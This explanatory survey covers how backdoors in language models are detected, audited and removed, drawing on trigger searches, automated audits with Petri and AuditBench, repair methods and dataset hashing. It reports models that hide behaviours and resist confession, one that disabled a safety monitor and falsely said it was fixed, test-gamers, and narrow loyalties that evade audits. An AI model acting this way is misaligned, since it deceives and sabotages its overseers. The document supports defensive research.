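If an attacker poisoned the pretraining data, a comparison with the base model may miss the backdoor, because both models have it. Another developer's model is less likely to share the backdoor, but Haselhorst and colleagues' results suggest that comparing with it would give a much weaker signal. Microsoft's scanner doesn't rely on a clean base model, but it would probably miss a backdoor from a few hundred pretraining documents, because those documents would make up a tiny share of what the model had learned and would not normally follow a chat marker.

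## ToxScreen: 800 backdoored models and no training data

In *ToxScreen*, a benchmark from July 2026, the defender has the suspect model's weights and knows which behaviour a backdoor would cause. They don't have the training data or a clean base model, don't know the trigger, and can't be sure that there is a backdoor. No other benchmark tests as directly what a defender can do without the training data.

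### Why the defender knows the behaviour but lacks the data

Hughes, Xing and colleagues defend both assumptions in *can we find whether models have been backdoored*, a post about the benchmark. Every language model has countless behaviours that resemble backdoors. For instance, putting "Respond Spanish:" before a question makes the model answer in Spanish. A search for any phrase that changes a model's behaviour would find mostly harmless ones, so the defender has to decide which behaviour matters.

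They go further and argue that nobody can find a well-made backdoor without knowing its target behaviour. This seems too strong, because BAIT and Microsoft's scanner have both found backdoors without being told the target behaviour, although mainly backdoors that produce a fixed response.

An auditor may not have the poisoned examples, because the attacker deleted them after training or because the auditor works for a different organisation. Draganov, who worked on ToxScreen, also led the Phantom Transfer study, in which checking the training data mostly failed. The post nonetheless calls such checks "easy", though in quotation marks.

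### The models

The benchmark contains about 800 models with four target behaviours:

- complying with harmful requests that the model would normally refuse
- labelling harmful prompts "safe" when acting as a safety filter
- answering ordinary questions in a strongly negative tone
- being negative about one famous person, Elon Musk, whenever he comes up

The simplest trigger is the token "pls". Another is a phrase that gives the year as 2027; the same phrase with 2026 has no effect. A third is the concept of Joe Biden. The training prompts refer to him in various ways, such as "POTUS Joe", and the test prompts use "Joe Biden", which never appears in training. A fourth is a style, the slang of young internet users. The trigger for the hostility to Musk is the subject itself.

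The poison rates are 1%, 5% and 10%, with most models at 10%. This matters because a detector that works at one training intensity may not work at another, as *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* found. The researchers fine-tuned six models with 1 to 70 billion weights, from the Llama, Qwen, OLMo and Gemma families, and trained a matching clean model for every configuration.

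The table shows the attack success rate, in per cent, of the strongest backdoor for each behaviour and model size.

| Target behaviour | 1B | 4B | 7B | 8B | 12B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complying with harmful requests | 38 | 22 | 64 | 82 | 79 | 40 |
| Labelling harmful prompts "safe" | 100 | 100 | 100 | 15 | 70 | 96 |
| Negative tone | 83 | 85 | 5 | 71 | 75 | 8 |
| Hostility to one person | 95 | 63 | 92 | 97 | 55 | 100 |

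Some of these backdoors barely work, so a defender can hardly find their triggers. Without the trigger, the same models showed the target behaviour at most 14% of the time, except for the 8B and 12B models with the first behaviour, which complied with 23% and 45% of harmful requests.

### Searching for the trigger with gradients

The researchers first tried to build the trigger from scratch with a method called Greedy Coordinate Gradient. It starts with a short string, uses the model's gradients to estimate which token swaps would make the feared behaviour more likely, tries a few hundred of them, keeps the best and repeats. They also tried versions that pushed the model's activations towards that behaviour.

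None of these searches recovered a planted trigger. They found jailbreaks instead, which are unplanted inputs that get a model past its refusals.

Entrants in a 2023 competition had the same problem, even though they had far more information. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes models with 1,000 planted triggers, ten for each of 100 target sentences. The entrants knew every target sentence and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find the triggers for the other 80. On a scale from 0 to 1, the winning team scored 0.987 for making the model produce the targets, but 0.167 for matching the planted triggers. Randomly chosen sentences of a similar kind would have scored between 0.14 and 0.17, because some of their words match by chance.

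A search of this kind stops at any string that produces the behaviour, and there are many more such strings than planted triggers. Maloyan and colleagues found that nearby strings often scored better than the planted triggers, so an optimiser that started at a planted trigger would often have moved away from it. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) suggests, only as a hypothesis, that the problem gets worse as models grow.

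### Ranking a list of candidates

A much simpler method did better. The researchers took about 24,000 random tokens from the model's vocabulary and added the planted trigger to the list. They inserted each candidate into about 150 test prompts, at the position where the trigger had appeared in training, and ranked the candidates by attack success rate.

The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 settings and in the top three in 17. By chance, it would come first about once in 24,000 tries, so the ranking is clearly better than chance. For example, the trigger came first in an 8B Llama model with a success rate of 97% and in a 7B OLMo model with 87%.

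But the defender's list in this test already included the trigger, so the result shows that the method can recognise a trigger, which is easier than discovering one. Llama 3.1 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so a random list of 24,000 would have less than a one-in-five chance of including a given single-token trigger. The defender could try the whole vocabulary, but this would take a lot of compute, with about 19 million responses for each position in the prompt. A two-token trigger would be much harder to find, because there are about 16 billion pairs of tokens, and the phrase giving the year is longer still.

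Candidate ranking is therefore most useful when something else supplies a shortlist. Microsoft's scanner, for instance, takes its candidates from text the model has memorised.

Even when the trigger is on the list, ranking it first may not help a defender identify it. The trigger ranked first in the 4B Qwen safety filter, but 97% of the random tokens also changed the label to "safe", so a defender would have had no reason to single it out. In the 8B Llama model that was supposed to refuse harmful requests, the median random token had a success rate of 53%. The trigger ranked only 23rd in the OLMo safety filter and 345th in the Qwen model with the refusal backdoor.

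*ToxScreen* treats such weakness as a clue in itself, since a model that almost any token can jailbreak is abnormal. The clue is useful to a defender who only wants a reason to reject the model, but it doesn't prove that anyone planted a backdoor, because careless fine-tuning could also weaken a model's refusals.

### Telling a backdoor from a jailbreak

A jailbreak and a trigger can produce exactly the same answer, so a defender who looks only at answers can't tell them apart. The researchers suspected that the two work differently inside the model. A jailbreak might weaken the signal that makes the model refuse but leave the mechanism that produces it running, while a trigger might bypass that mechanism.

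To test this, they first measured the refusal signal $B$, which is how far the model's activations $h$ point along a direction $\hat{d}$ associated with refusing. They then measured how strongly the input $x$ and the weights $\theta$ act together on that signal:

$$B(\theta,x) = h(\theta,x)\cdot\hat{d}, \qquad M = \frac{\partial^2 B}{\partial\theta\,\partial x}$$

Each entry of the matrix $M$ describes how a small change to one part of the input alters the signal's sensitivity to one weight. The size of the whole matrix, $\sigma_1$, is the most that $M$ can stretch any vector. For a candidate $c$, the score is the ratio

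$$\rho(c) = \frac{\sigma_1(\text{prompt with } c)}{\sigma_1(\text{prompt without } c)}$$

A low ratio means the candidate has disconnected the refusal signal from the weights that normally produce it. The ratio measures curvature because $M$ contains second derivatives.

Suppose a model has one weight $\theta$ and one input $x$, both equal to 2, and its refusal signal is $B = g\theta x + b$. Normally $g = 1$ and $b = 0$, so the signal is 4. The model refuses if the signal is above 2. A jailbreak sets $b$ to −3.2, which lowers the signal to 0.8. A trigger sets $g$ to 0.2, which also gives 0.8. The model complies in both cases, but $M$ equals $g$ here, so the jailbreak has a ratio of 1 and the trigger has a ratio of 0.2.

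In the benchmark, the researchers took the candidates with a success rate of at least 30% and kept those with a ratio of 0.80 or less. This removed most of the jailbreaks and kept nearly all the planted triggers. The separation may look cleaner than it is, because the plot has one point for every ordinary candidate but only one averaged point per model size for the planted triggers, and averaging can hide individual misses. The 0.80 cut-off is also looser than the method's stated 0.70.

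Hughes and colleagues report a weaker result for an earlier version of the curvature method, which recovered the trigger 42% of the time, compared with 0% for gradient search. Even this comparison favours the curvature method, because it chose from a prepared list while the gradient searches had to construct a string.

The idea builds on *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026), which argues that a backdoor has to rely on weight changes that hardly affect normal behaviour, since otherwise ordinary tests would reveal it. Their detector makes many small random changes to the weights and records how the model's loss changes on a few trusted examples and on a new input. For the cooking assistant, a change that hurts its answer about boiling eggs will probably hurt its answer about soup too, but may have little effect on its praise of turnips.

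On language models, this method rated a triggered input as more suspicious than a clean one at least 98% of the time, even when an attacker had disguised the model's activations. But it checks inputs one at a time, so it can detect a trigger only after someone has typed it.

### A warning sign that needs a clean model

The backdoors also shifted some models' scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, by up to 10 percentage points compared with the matching clean models. The refusal backdoors lowered the score, while the two kinds of negativity raised it. On three other general tests, the average change for each behaviour stayed within about 2.5 points.

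*ToxScreen* concludes that defenders can use ordinary benchmark scores to spot tampering. But the researchers measured the shift against a clean model trained on the same data without the poison, which a defender in ToxScreen's setup doesn't have. A defender who sees a TruthfulQA score of 50% can't tell whether the clean model would have scored 40% or 60%. They could look up the original model's published score, but harmless fine-tuning may shift the score too. To set an alarm threshold, they would need to know how much scores vary among many clean fine-tuned models.

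A developer has an advantage because they can compare successive versions of their own model and investigate a sudden change. A careful attacker might also avoid the side effect. Hughes and colleagues describe their own backdoors as crude and say many damage the model so much that nobody would deploy it.

If the defender has the base model, they can learn much more. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) subtracted the base model's weights from the suspect's, found the directions that changed most, and translated them into ranked lists of words. In 11 of 12 tests on a model with 4 billion weights, a word that named the hidden behaviour was among the first ten. The defender could use these lists to identify a likely target behaviour, which they have to know in advance with ToxScreen.

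However, a difference from the base model can mislead. Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained control models on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. Their method for finding triggers ranked the trigger just as high in these harmless controls. It had detected only that the model had learned to recognize a phrase, so the defender still has to test whether the phrase changes the model's behavior.

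### Triggers that are topics or styles

Candidate ranking assumes that the trigger is a string the defender can insert into a prompt, which isn't true when the trigger is a style. A slang word or two might partly set off the slang backdoor, but the defender would need to rewrite whole prompts in many different styles.

It is hard to identify exactly which topic triggers a backdoor, and attackers also have trouble limiting a backdoor to one topic. In an 8B Llama model with the Biden backdoor, phrases about Donald Trump and Barack Obama activated the backdoor up to 97% of the time, although neither was part of the trigger. The curvature ratio for these phrases was only 0.14 to 0.22, so they counted as triggers too. The model had apparently learned to respond to prominent American politicians in general.

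*Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports similar leakage from a trigger about ducks. The phrase "it quacks like a duck" produced harmful answers 23.8% of the time, compared with 17.5% for the trigger used in training.

This leakage makes the backdoor easier for a defender to find, because a question about a related subject may be enough to produce the hidden behaviour. The defender would then know the general subject and could narrow it down with further questions.

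A defender who knows the target behaviour can sometimes work out the trigger from it. If they fear hostility towards Musk, they only have to ask the model about Musk. If they don't know who the target is, they could ask the same questions about a few thousand public figures and look for unusually negative answers, although they would have to allow for people who get bad press anyway.

In other cases the behaviour reveals little about when it occurs. Qin, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, therefore searched the model's internal concepts instead of its tokens. They looked for a change to the activations that would make the model give the known response to ordinary prompts. They then compared this change with a dictionary of internal features, each with a short description such as "astrological signs".

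The method recovered all three planted topics in the simple test models. One model gave its secret response only when a prompt mentioned both fruit and snow sports, and the method found both topics. In another test, one researcher planted a trigger that combined astrology with prophetic language, and a second researcher, who knew only the response, identified the trigger.

These were easy cases because each response was a fixed sentence that usually hinted at the topic. When Qin and colleagues taught a model the false claim that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas, the search found changes that made the model warn about bananas, but none that pointed to peanuts. The search also did poorly on an ordinary model with no backdoor, where it mostly failed to find the concept of Mars when starting from the answer "Phobos and Deimos". Qin and colleagues couldn't tell whether realistic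 triggers are inherently harder to reconstruct or their tools were too weak.

ToxScreen's developers think the most dangerous triggers are those that depend on a model's awareness of its situation, such as whether it is in real use or being tested. No token represents this awareness, so an auditor who wants to activate such a backdoor has to convince the model that nobody is testing it.

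## Behavioural audits of models trained to misbehave

A behavioural audit needs less access than any other model-only defence, and the auditor doesn't need to know the target behaviour in advance. But the auditor has to see the model misbehave, so audits suit models that misbehave in many situations much better than models with a narrow backdoor.

### How an automated audit works

Auditing by hand is slow. Someone has to invent situations, write fake emails and files for the model to work with, and read everything it does. Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, gives most of this work to other AI models:

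1. A researcher writes seed instructions, each of which describes a situation or behaviour to test.
2. For each seed, an auditor model plans a scenario and plays every part except the suspect model's. It can send messages as a user, invent tools and their results, go back to an earlier point and try something else, or write the opening words of the suspect's reply.
3. A judge model scores each transcript for qualities such as deception and excessive agreement with the user.
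4. A person reads the transcripts with the most worrying scores.

For the cooking assistant, a seed might be an instruction to test whether it promotes any food without a reason. The auditor could pose as a customer planning a dinner, invent a shop's stock list and ask for a menu. The judge would find nothing wrong unless the auditor happened to mention a copper kettle.

Petri had 111 seeds at first and 181 by January 2026. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) explains that the scores are mainly useful for comparing models, because the absolute scores depend on how many seeds could produce a given behaviour.

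Many models can also recognise a test and may behave better during one. Petri 2.0 therefore has more realistic seeds and a filter that makes the auditor rewrite implausible messages. Together, these changes reduced signs of test awareness in Claude models by a median of 47%. Anthropic developed them by looking for models that said they were in a test, so it is less clear how much the changes help with models that notice a test but don't say so. The realistic scenarios also made the new opportunities to misbehave less obvious, so some models missed them.

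Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and has since handed the tool's development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit. An add-on for Petri 3.0 can run tests with a model's real standing instructions and surrounding software.

### Three saboteurs and two benign models

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Anthropic's own audits would catch a model that was trying to harm the company. The study used five versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5, all with extra knowledge of Anthropic's internal work. Two were benign, two had learned to sabotage Anthropic's work from examples of mostly subtle sabotage, and one had learned to do so from examples of open destruction. When the auditor asked the destructive model to repair a crashing safety monitor, the model disabled the monitor's checks and reported that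 the problem was fixed.

The researchers ran an internal version of Petri with the settings of a real pre-release audit, which produces about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 seeds. Sam Bowman, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to decide which of the five models were saboteurs. He classified all five correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model. Random guessing would get all five right about 1 time in 32, so the examples of sabotage he found are stronger evidence than the perfect score.

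The auditing agent's own report and average scores exposed only the destructive model. The judge had almost always flagged the other two models' sabotage in individual transcripts, but averaging hid it. Suppose a benign model's 2,100 transcripts have an average score of 0.20 for misbehaviour. A saboteur has the same average in 2,080 transcripts and scores 0.90 in the 20 that show clear sabotage. Its overall average is

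$$\frac{2080 \times 0.20 + 20 \times 0.90}{2100} \approx 0.207$$

If individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.25, the difference between two models' averages will vary by about 0.008 by chance, so a rise of 0.007 could easily be chance. But sorting the transcripts by score will probably put most of the 20 near the top. Bowman found much of his evidence this way, including among the transcripts that scored highest for bizarre behaviour.

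Averaging was less useful because the benign models misbehaved more than the Claude models Anthropic releases. All three saboteurs and both benign models would have stood out when compared with the released Sonnet 4.5.

Nobody had trained the sabotaging models to hide from an audit. One model wrote in its reasoning that it had a hidden goal of sabotaging Anthropic, and also that the situation might be a test. The sabotage had also spread to some coding tasks unrelated to Anthropic, which gave the auditor more chances to see it.

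Treutlein and colleagues expect that a model whose sabotage always looks like honest mistakes would be much harder to audit. No single transcript would be convincing, so the auditor would have to compare average performance over many tasks. They had not seen their auditing agents do this effectively.

### AuditBench: 56 models and 13 sets of tools

An earlier Anthropic project, *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), measured how well an AI investigator could work alone. The investigator uncovered one test model's hidden goal in 13% of attempts, or 42% when the researchers pooled the findings of many investigators. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) extended this kind of test to 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours.

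Some of these behaviours, such as flattery, appear in most conversations, while others appear only in certain contexts. For example, one model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers but treats everyone else normally, and another favours Russia's interests when discussing policy.

Half the models learned their behaviour from example conversations, and half from invented documents describing it. Sheshadri and colleagues report in their announcement that the document-trained models at first confessed to the behaviour on about 51% of test prompts, and the conversation-trained ones on about 9%. The team therefore trained every model not to confess. The milder method trained the model on answers with any confession edited out, and the stronger one also penalised confessions.

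The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a relatively small model. It could chat with the suspect model in all 13 set-ups, and in 12 of them it also had one extra tool. After investigating, it made up to ten guesses and succeeded if any described the hidden behaviour. The table shows selected results, averaged over all 56 models and 16 attempts at each.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
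| Continuing raw text, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Continuing a supplied opening, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without the helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Petri's transcripts and summaries | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools are all black-box methods. They helped only when a second AI model wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts at once and returned all the responses. Without this help, the investigator made no use of raw text completion in two-thirds of the attempts where it was available. It also tended to supply openings that the suspect model would probably have written anyway. These failures reflect the investigator's limits as much as the tools', and Sheshadri and colleagues think a more capable investigator might need less help.

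The tools that read or changed activations often produced evidence that the investigator couldn't use. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected test answers. A list of its active internal features pointed to programming problems, but the investigator asked only general coding questions and missed the cheating. Steering models towards honesty was misleading because it made them admit to faults they didn't have.

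A similar feature list did raise the investigator's success with a model that was sceptical of AI regulation, from one attempt in 16 to eight. But raw text completion with the helper found the behaviour 15 times.

Petri's results show how much an audit depends on its seed instructions. Most of the standard ones were about high-stakes sabotage, which few of the 14 behaviours involved. The investigator found excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 attempts with Petri's transcripts, compared with 17 when it could only chat with the model. But it found a preoccupation with animal welfare in only 37 attempts with the transcripts, down from 60 with chat alone, partly because it spent its time following up Petri's suggestions.

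How a model was trained greatly affected how hard it was to audit. Averaged across the tools, the investigator succeeded 51.3% of the time on models trained on documents with the milder training against confession, but only 22.2% of the time on models trained on conversations with the stronger training. On the second group, nine of the 12 extra tools did worse than chat alone, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

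Raw text completion reached 86.6% on the easier group, probably because it prompted the models to produce text like the documents they had learned from. Poisoned instruction data is more like the example conversations, so a defender's results are likely to be closer to those for the harder group.

Every AuditBench model has a planted behaviour, so these success rates don't measure how often the investigator would wrongly report one in a clean model. The researchers also found a fault that nobody had planted. Some models finished their own message and then wrote the user's next one, which happened in 20.3% of the 11,060 investigation transcripts scanned. The researchers traced this to faulty examples in the models' training data, corrected them, retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments.

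### The chance of meeting a trigger

A fault that appears in one transcript in five is hard to miss, but a rare trigger may never come up. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, give the chance that at least one of $n$ queries produces a behaviour as

$$P = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that query $i$ produces it. If every query has the same probability $p$, this becomes $1-(1-p)^n$. For an audit of 2,100 conversations, it gives:

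| Share of conversations showing the behaviour | Chance of seeing it at least once |
|---|---|
| 1% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 88% |
| 0.01% | 19% |
| 0.001% | 2.1% |

Suppose one random cooking question in 100,000 mentions a copper kettle, and the backdoor works 92% of the time. Then the probability that a random question reveals the backdoor is $p = 0.0000092$, and 2,100 questions have a 1.9% chance of revealing it at least once. The auditor would need about 75,000 questions for a 50% chance.

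A trigger that is an arbitrary string is far harder to find. Llama 3.1's vocabulary allows about 16 billion two-token triggers, so an auditor who tried 2,100 of them at random would find the right one in about one of every eight million audits. Ranking candidate triggers, as in *ToxScreen*, avoids this problem only if the real trigger is already among the candidates.

A clean result is weak evidence that a model doesn't misbehave. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) explains that $n$ random samples will almost always show nothing if a behaviour's probability is well below $1/n$, whether that probability is one in ten billion or far smaller. If an auditor sees no misbehaviour in 2,100 conversations, the true rate could still be about 0.14%, by the same calculation as for Microsoft's scanner. That limit applies only to the kinds of conversation in the audit.

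Jones and colleagues used a small test to predict the risk from a much larger set of queries. They measured how likely each query was to produce a bad answer, even if it hadn't produced one, and extrapolated from the most dangerous queries. When they used 900 queries to predict the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk.

This method probably wouldn't work for a well-made backdoor. It assumes that risk rises smoothly from the worst test queries to the worst queries in use, but a trigger can abruptly raise the probability of misbehaviour from almost nothing to 92%.

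### Broad changes and narrow backdoors

Auditors don't choose prompts at random, so they can do much better than these calculations suggest when the behaviour depends on a subject or situation they would think to try. Several kinds of poisoned behaviour are within reach:

- **General preferences and habits.** In AuditBench, ordinary conversation was enough to find flattery, self-promotion and attempts to make users emotionally attached. Direct questions also raised suspicion about the simple Phantom Transfer models, though much less often about most of the backdoored ones.
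- **Harmful behaviour that spreads.** Emergent misalignment affects subjects unrelated to the training data, so an auditor has many chances to see it.
- **Topics and situations that audits cover.** Treutlein and colleagues' auditor found sabotage even in models that openly sabotaged less than 1% of ordinary users' coding tasks, because it could create suitable situations.
- **Triggers that the model gives away.** When AuditBench's investigator had the model that flattered Anthropic researchers write the user's messages, some of the invented users said they worked at Anthropic. With this clue, it found the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one version and 14 on another, both with the milder training against confession.

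The last method resembles Microsoft's scanner and may likewise work less well when poison is rare. About half of the 6,000 example conversations for each conversation-trained model came from attempts to demonstrate the hidden behaviour, so the model had many chances to memorise the context.

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, tested a situation-dependent behaviour that is much narrower than general sabotage. They trained three models, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters, to encourage extreme actions only when a user's views suggested that those actions would benefit one particular politician. The models did this in about 70% of test conversations that met this condition, and in at most 1% of similar conversations about other politicians.

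The researchers then gave auditors different amounts of information. Auditors using five simple questioning techniques never found the loyalty without the politician's name, even when they were told what kind of user activated it. With the name, the best technique succeeded 10% to 17% of the time, depending on the model. Audits with Petri didn't reliably distinguish the trained models from untrained ones unless the auditor was given both the name and the activating condition. Even then, some untrained models gave answers that looked loyal, which made the comparison harder.

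An auditor could test each combination of likely politicians and conditions. With 100 politicians and 50 conditions, there would be 5,000 combinations, and at 20 conversations each, the audit would need 100,000 conversations.

Lamerton and Roger also trained three models on the same kind of poison diluted with ordinary chats, and checked both the models and their training data. No simple questioning technique succeeded more than 3.3% of the time on these models, even with the politician's name. To check the data, they had Claude Haiku 4.5 read 100 random training conversations from each mixture and rate how concerning they were.

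| Poison rate | Conversations with the highest rating | Of these, poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 |

A random sample of 100 should contain about 12, 6 and 3 poisoned conversations respectively. The monitor therefore gave its highest rating to roughly a third to a half of the poisoned conversations and about 2% of the clean ones. These counts are very small. The poison also openly encouraged extreme acts, so it was much easier to recognise than Phantom Transfer's. Still, for this attack, reading 100 training conversations gave a defender a better lead than questioning the finished model.

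## What publishing a training dataset adds

If the cooking company publishes its 10,000 question-and-answer pairs along with its assistant, outsiders can screen the pairs before training on them. If a customer reports the turnips, outsiders can also trace the fault to particular pairs, as Goodfire did with OLMo's public preference data. They can check that their copy of the file matches the one the company released and train the assistant again themselves.

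The company could do all of this without publishing anything. Publishing the dataset lets more people look for poisoning, and look again when better detectors appear. It also lets people who don't trust the company check for themselves, although they need some reason to believe that the published pairs are the ones the model was trained on.

### Retraining on the same data

Suppose the published pairs are clean, but the contractor who trained the assistant secretly added 50 pairs about copper kettles that teach it to praise turnips. An outsider who fine-tunes the base model on the published pairs gets an assistant that hasn't learned to praise turnips. The outsider can do this without knowing the trigger or even suspecting a backdoor.

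If a prankster put the 50 pairs into the published file, however, retraining on that file produces another assistant that praises turnips. The outsider has to find and remove the poisoned pairs before retraining. Finding only some of them may be enough, as it would have been against Boisvert and colleagues' attack on τ-Bench, but an outsider can't know in advance how many pairs a backdoor needs to work.

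Once someone has seen the bad behaviour, retraining can also help locate its cause. If the retrained assistant still praises turnips, the poison is probably in the published pairs or the base model. If it doesn't, someone probably used other data or tampered with the training. The outsider has to compare the two models' behaviour, because comparing their weights proves little. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) explain in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* that small hardware variations mean two runs never end with exactly the same weights, even with identical data and settings.

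Fine-tuning on 10,000 pairs takes little computing power, but it leaves any backdoor in the base model in place. The outsider would need the pretraining data and far more computing power to remove that backdoor, because they would have to repeat the pretraining.

### Repairing a model without its data

A defender who can't retrain can try to remove the backdoor from the trained model. Two recent methods do this by adding more backdoors.

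The first is Locphylax, from *Backdoor Collapse* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026). The defender chooses two new triggers and trains the suspect model to answer both with a harmless phrase, such as "What can I say". The training also pulls the model's final-layer activations for the two triggers closer together. Lin and colleagues found that the unknown backdoor tends to merge with the two new ones, so its trigger starts producing the harmless phrase too. The defender then trains the model to respond normally to the two new triggers, which mostly disables the unknown trigger too.

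For the cooking assistant, the new triggers could be a purple ladle and a tin whisk. If the method works, the assistant also starts answering questions about copper kettles with "What can I say", and teaching it to answer ladle and whisk questions properly then fixes its answers about kettles too.

Lin and colleagues tested this on three models with single words, phrases or whole paragraphs as triggers. Before any repair, the backdoors worked 88% to 100% of the time. The table shows the average attack success rate (%) after three kinds of repair. Fine-Mixing blends the suspect model's weights with those of a clean model, so the defender must have a clean model.

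| Model | Fine-tuning on clean data | Fine-Mixing | Locphylax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 41.5 | 18.7 | 5.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 90.3 | 27.5 | 2.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 89.6 | 9.4 | 4.4 |

Accuracy on the models' normal task hardly changed. Locphylax also reduced the success rate to between 0% and 8.25% for backdoors that attackers planted through human-feedback training or by editing the weights directly.

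The 4.41% average comes from the nine combinations of model and trigger behind this table, all using one sentiment classification dataset. In Lin and colleagues' most detailed example, the backdoor only added "Aha" to the start of the answer. A backdoor with more varied output might be harder to overwrite. The method also assumes that the defender has a clean subset of the training data, so someone with only the model would need to find similar examples elsewhere.

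Li and Kim (2026), in *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*, plant backdoors in copies of the suspect model to learn which parts of it a backdoor uses. They make six pairs of copies. In each pair, they fine-tune one copy on 500 ordinary instruction examples and the other on the same examples plus poisoned versions of them. Both copies inherit any backdoor the suspect model already had, so subtracting one copy from the other mostly cancels that backdoor and leaves the effect of the new poison.

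They then score each channel, a small unit in the layers that do much of the processing between attention steps. If $\Delta_{i,j}$ is the difference in channel $j$ between the two copies in pair $i$, and there are $N$ pairs, the score is

$$s_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\|\Delta_{i,j}\| + \lambda\,\frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<k}\max\big(0,\cos(\Delta_{i,j},\Delta_{k,j})\big)$$

The first term is high if poison changes the channel a lot, and the second is high if different backdoors change it in the same direction. With $\lambda$ set to 0.01, the second term adds at most 0.01. Li and Kim tested the effect of the second term in one case, and it made little difference to removal. The attack success rate was 10.3% without the term and 10.7% with it, although the model kept slightly more of its general ability with it.

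Finally, they reset the highest-scoring channels (3% in Llama 2 7B and 8% in the 13B version) to random values and fine-tune the model on about 200 clean examples. Averaged over five attacks, the success rate of backdoors that made the model insult users fell from 28% to 2% in the 7B model and from 52% to 3% in the 13B model. For backdoors that made it refuse harmless requests, the rate fell from 82% to 7% in the 7B model, but only from 88% to 26% in the 13B model. Fine-tuning on the same 200 examples without resetting any channels had almost no effect.

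The defender has to guess roughly what the backdoor does, so the title's "without prior knowledge" is too strong. When Li and Kim chose the channels using insult backdoors, the repair reduced the success rates of four other attacks that produced insults to 5% or less, but it reduced a refusal backdoor's success rate only from 99% to 84%.

The repair's settings are also hard to choose. For Mistral, the repair also had to change the attention mechanism. In one test, the attack success rate was 53% after the repair altered two attention heads (separate parts of that mechanism) and 8% after it altered eight. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't measure these rates, so they can't tell which setting worked. They could tune the repair on a backdoor they planted themselves, but the best setting for that backdoor may not work well on the attacker's.

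The table compares retraining with repair for three sources of a backdoor.

| Source of the backdoor | Retraining on the published data | Retraining after deleting the poison | Repairing the finished model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trainer used secret data or altered the model | Removes it | No poison to delete | Weakened it in most tests |
| Poison in the published data | Plants it again | Removes it if too few poisoned examples remain | Weakened it in most tests |
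| A poisoned base model, with only the fine-tuning data published | Usually leaves it | Usually leaves it | Weakened it in most tests |

Repair is more practical for a large model, since Li and Kim's method needs only a dozen short fine-tuning runs and a final one. But repair changes the model even if it had no backdoor, and it doesn't reveal what the attacker wanted. Someone who finds the poisoned examples in a public dataset learns the trigger and the target behaviour, and can warn everyone else who has trained on the same file.

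### Checking the file

Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions. Each user downloads the pictures separately, sometimes years after the maintainer compiled the list, and by then an address may lead to a different picture.

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, found a serious weakness in ten popular datasets whose contents users download from the web. Web domains expire, and whoever buys an expired domain controls what later users download from it. They estimated that \$60 would have been enough to control 0.01% of the images in either of two datasets with at least 400 million entries. The maintainer's original copy could therefore be clean while a later user's copy of the same dataset is poisoned.

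Their defence uses cryptographic hashes such as SHA-256, the file fingerprints that NIST also recommends. Changing one comma in the cooking data would produce a completely different hash, and there is no known practical way to make two different files with the same hash. The maintainer publishes a hash of each picture as first collected. The user hashes each downloaded picture and discards any whose hash doesn't match the published one.

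Publishing hashes helps only if users check them. Two of the ten datasets already had hashes when Carlini and colleagues began, but of the six most popular download scripts for each, only one included a check. The researchers contacted the maintainers, who then added SHA-256 hashes to six datasets. The researchers also added a checking option to the most widely used download tool.

Requiring every file to match its original hash discards a lot of harmless data, because resizing or re-encoding a picture changes its hash. Carlini and colleagues had the original files for a dataset of 3.3 million images from 2018. In 2023, 2.9 million of these were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes, so a user who insisted on a match would lose two-thirds of the dataset. Perceptual hashes tolerate such small changes, but an attacker can design a poisoned picture to match the original's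 perceptual hash.

Hashes also can't detect poison that was already in the data when the maintainer collected it. Wikipedia, for example, publishes regular snapshots of its articles, and a snapshot can keep a malicious edit that an editor removes from the live article a few minutes later. Every user's copy would then match the official hash and contain the same bad edit. Carlini and colleagues suggest delaying each snapshot's release so that it can include later corrections by trusted editors. They estimate that editors would catch 50% of malicious edits within five minutes and about 90% within a day.

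### Checking that the model used the file

A matching hash shows that an outsider has the published dataset, but not that the developer trained the model on it.

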